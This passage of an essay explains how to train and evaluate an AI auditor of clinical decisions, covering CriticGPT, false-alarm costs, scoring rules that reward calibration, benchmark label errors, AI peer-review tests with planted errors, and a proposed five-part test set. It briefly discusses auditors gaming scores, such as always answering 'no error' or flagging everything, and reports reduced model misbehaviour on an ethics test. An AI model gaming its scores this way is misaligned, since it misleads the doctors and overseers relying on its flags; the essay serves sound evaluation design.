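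The contractors were told to prefer accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. But longer critiques tended to cover more real bugs, though they also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues added a setting that controlled how strongly the system favoured critiques with more comments, so users could choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

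Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a planted bug. A model trained this way may learn to assume that something is always wrong, so an auditor also needs to train on many files in which the right answer is to report nothing.

By 2025 OpenAI was putting precision first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. Their formula for the value of a flag is:

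value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

A flag is worth raising if p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F), where p is the probability that the flag is correct, S is what a correct flag saves, V is the effort of checking it and F is the harm of a false alarm, all measured in the same units. Suppose V is 1 and F is 4. A flag that could save 20 units is worth raising if it is more than 21% likely to be right, but one that could save only 2 units needs a probability above 83%.

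They also advise against using the same checker to train models and to review people's work. A checker used to train a code-writing model can be oversensitive, because it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. If a hospital used such a checker as an auditor, doctors would have to deal with its false alarms.

An auditor also needs a reason to admit that a file doesn't contain the answer. The invented scores below provide one.

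| Auditor's answer | The decision was an error | The decision was sound or defensible | The deciding fact is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| No error | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Cannot be determined | 0 | 0 | +1, if it names the missing fact |

When the file is complete and the probability of an error is p, answering "error" earns 4p − 3 points on average and answering "no error" earns 1 − 2p. The auditor scores best by answering "error" if p is above 75%, "no error" if p is below 50%, and "cannot be determined" in between. It can't score well by always answering "cannot be determined", because that earns nothing on complete files.

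These scores can still be misleading if errors are rare. When 5 of 100 complete files contain an error, an auditor that answers "no error" every time gets 90 of the 100 available points. The training set should therefore contain about as many errors as sound decisions. The hospital then has to adjust the auditor's probabilities to the real error rate, because they will otherwise reflect a training set in which about half the files contain an error.

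Developers can train an auditor to state honest probabilities by setting its penalty to the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of an error is p and the auditor states q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q = p, so overstating or understating the chance of an error raises the average penalty.

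Rewards also depend on correct labels. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores from patients' records. They estimate that at least 27% of the test's reference answers were wrong or impossible to calculate from the record. Their corrected version counts "N/A" as the right answer when the record lacks the necessary information. On cases that physicians had labelled, a model trained on the corrected answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher than one trained on the originals. The researchers also corrected wrong numbers, so the credit for "N/A" can't explain the whole gain.

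Using an AI judge to give out the rewards would be cheaper, but the auditor would learn the judge's faults. The judge in Chen and colleagues' study labeled twice as many decisions potentially unsafe as physicians did, and an auditor trained on its rewards would learn to do the same.

### Training on reasons and training on cases

Developers also shape a model's behaviour through written principles. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated, with confidence that matches the evidence, even when this puts it at odds with official scientific bodies. Anthropic also wants Claude to know the limits of its expertise, and to say when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the final decision of the person it works for. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer highest and a confident wrong answer lowest. It ranks giving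 no answer above giving a wrong answer, even a hedged one.

These principles suit an auditor, but they don't settle the hard cases. An auditor works for the hospital, so respecting the hospital's decision doesn't protect the doctor under review. Calibration is also difficult when the model has no information that a minority school exists, because nothing then lowers its confidence.

Developers can train a model on examples of correct behaviour or on the reasons behind it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared these approaches on older Claude models. Training on cases similar to a test of fictional ethical dilemmas improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a very different task from the test, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's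 constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why, also helped.

An auditor might benefit in the same way. If it trains only on verdicts about prostate cancer, it may learn that monitoring is acceptable without learning to look for competent supporters, sound reasons and proper follow-up. Training examples should explain each verdict and come from several professions. The auditor would still need knowledge of each field, since it couldn't work out from general principles what particle physicists publish. Training on explanations also doesn't always carry over to new tasks. When Ding and colleagues used explanations to teach small models to recognise later facts, the models improved much less on long articles than on short answers.

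### Planted errors and unknown precision

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran 11 AI reviewers on them. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the 11 together caught 93. The seven that none caught were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Litvak tested models from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

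Recall was easy to measure because Litvak had a list of the planted errors. Precision was harder to measure because a criticism that matched no planted error could be either a false alarm or a real flaw in the original paper. GPT-5.5 made 512 criticisms. If each planted error it caught accounted for one of them, 441 were left, and its precision could have been anywhere from 14% to 100%, depending on how many of those were real flaws.

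Experts would have had to check each of the 441 criticisms to find out. The scientists who rated criticisms of *Nature*-family papers took about nine and a half minutes on each, so checking them all would take about 70 hours for one reviewer and ten papers. The reviewers that caught more planted errors also tended to make more criticisms.

One partial solution is to limit the number of flags. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to plant errors that undermined a main claim in machine-learning papers, producing 713 test cases. Each tested model had to rank the errors it suspected. GPT-5 included the planted error in its top three 19% of the time and in its top ten 39% of the time. The limit stops a model from scoring well by flagging every sentence, but it doesn't test whether the model can say that a sound paper has no errors. A model can also lose points for ranking a real,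 previously unknown error above the planted one. To make this less likely, *FLAWS* used only papers that had passed peer review.

### A proposed test set

A test set for an auditor needs decisions that look wrong but aren't, as well as planted errors. The one proposed here has five parts.

| Part | Files | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 200 files with one error each | Recall, reported separately for false statements, slips, omissions and poor judgments |
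| Decoys | 200 files with a defensible minority judgment, each with a twin in which the same choice is an error | Share of decoys flagged as errors, and share of pairs in which both verdicts are right |
| Outcome pairs | 100 decisions, each with a good and a bad ending | Share flagged with the bad ending minus share flagged with the good one |
| Missing facts | 100 files without the deciding fact, and the same files with it | Share answered "cannot be determined" in each version |
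| Ordinary files | 200 unaltered files chosen at random | Precision, after specialists check every flag |

The planted errors should be hard to find. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts. They also trained small models to detect whether somebody had tampered with the code, in case the edits left an obvious trace, and the small models had little success. A hospital could run both checks on its own files. Many of the planted errors should be omissions, like Urologist B's missed tests, because omissions are common in medicine and hard for AI reviewers to detect.

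A decoy belongs in the set only if independent specialists have defended the choice with sound reasons, based on what was known at the time. Its twin shows the same choice in a case where it isn't justified. For example, a decoy might show a man with low-risk cancer who chose monitoring in 2012, and its twin would show the same man choosing monitoring despite a biopsy report of a much more aggressive cancer. Without the twins, an auditor could get a perfect score on the decoys by never questioning an unusual choice. An auditor that guesses at random will get both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs.

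In the outcome pairs, the score is the gap between how often the auditor flags decisions when the patient dies and how often it flags the same decisions when the patient recovers. A perfect auditor scores zero. An auditor that flags 30 of the 100 decisions when the patient dies and 18 when the patient recovers has a gap of 12 percentage points. Some of the decisions should be real errors, because an auditor could also be too lenient when careless treatment happens to end well.

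The files with missing facts help test whether an auditor reaches verdicts without enough information or declines to reach them when it has enough. An auditor that answers "cannot be determined" for 90% of the incomplete files is doing well, unless it gives the same answer for half of the complete ones.

The five scores should stay separate, because an average could hide a serious fault. Suppose auditor X finds 96% of planted errors but flags 60% of decoys, while auditor Y finds 80% and flags 8%. X would score higher on a test of planted errors alone. Suppose both then review 1,000 ordinary decisions, of which 50 are errors and 150 are defensible minority judgments, and neither flags any of the other 800. At the same rates, X would make 48 correct flags and 90 false accusations, a precision of 35%. Y would make 40 correct flags and 12 false accusations, a precision of 77%. X might still be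 the better choice for raising questions privately with doctors, but its flags should not go on anyone's record.

If an auditor flags none of the 200 decoys, its true rate of false accusations on similar files could still be about 1.5%. The test also gives little evidence about specialties it doesn't cover. The hospital should therefore include in the test some specialties that were absent from the auditor's training, and replace the files regularly so that newer models can't have learned the answers.
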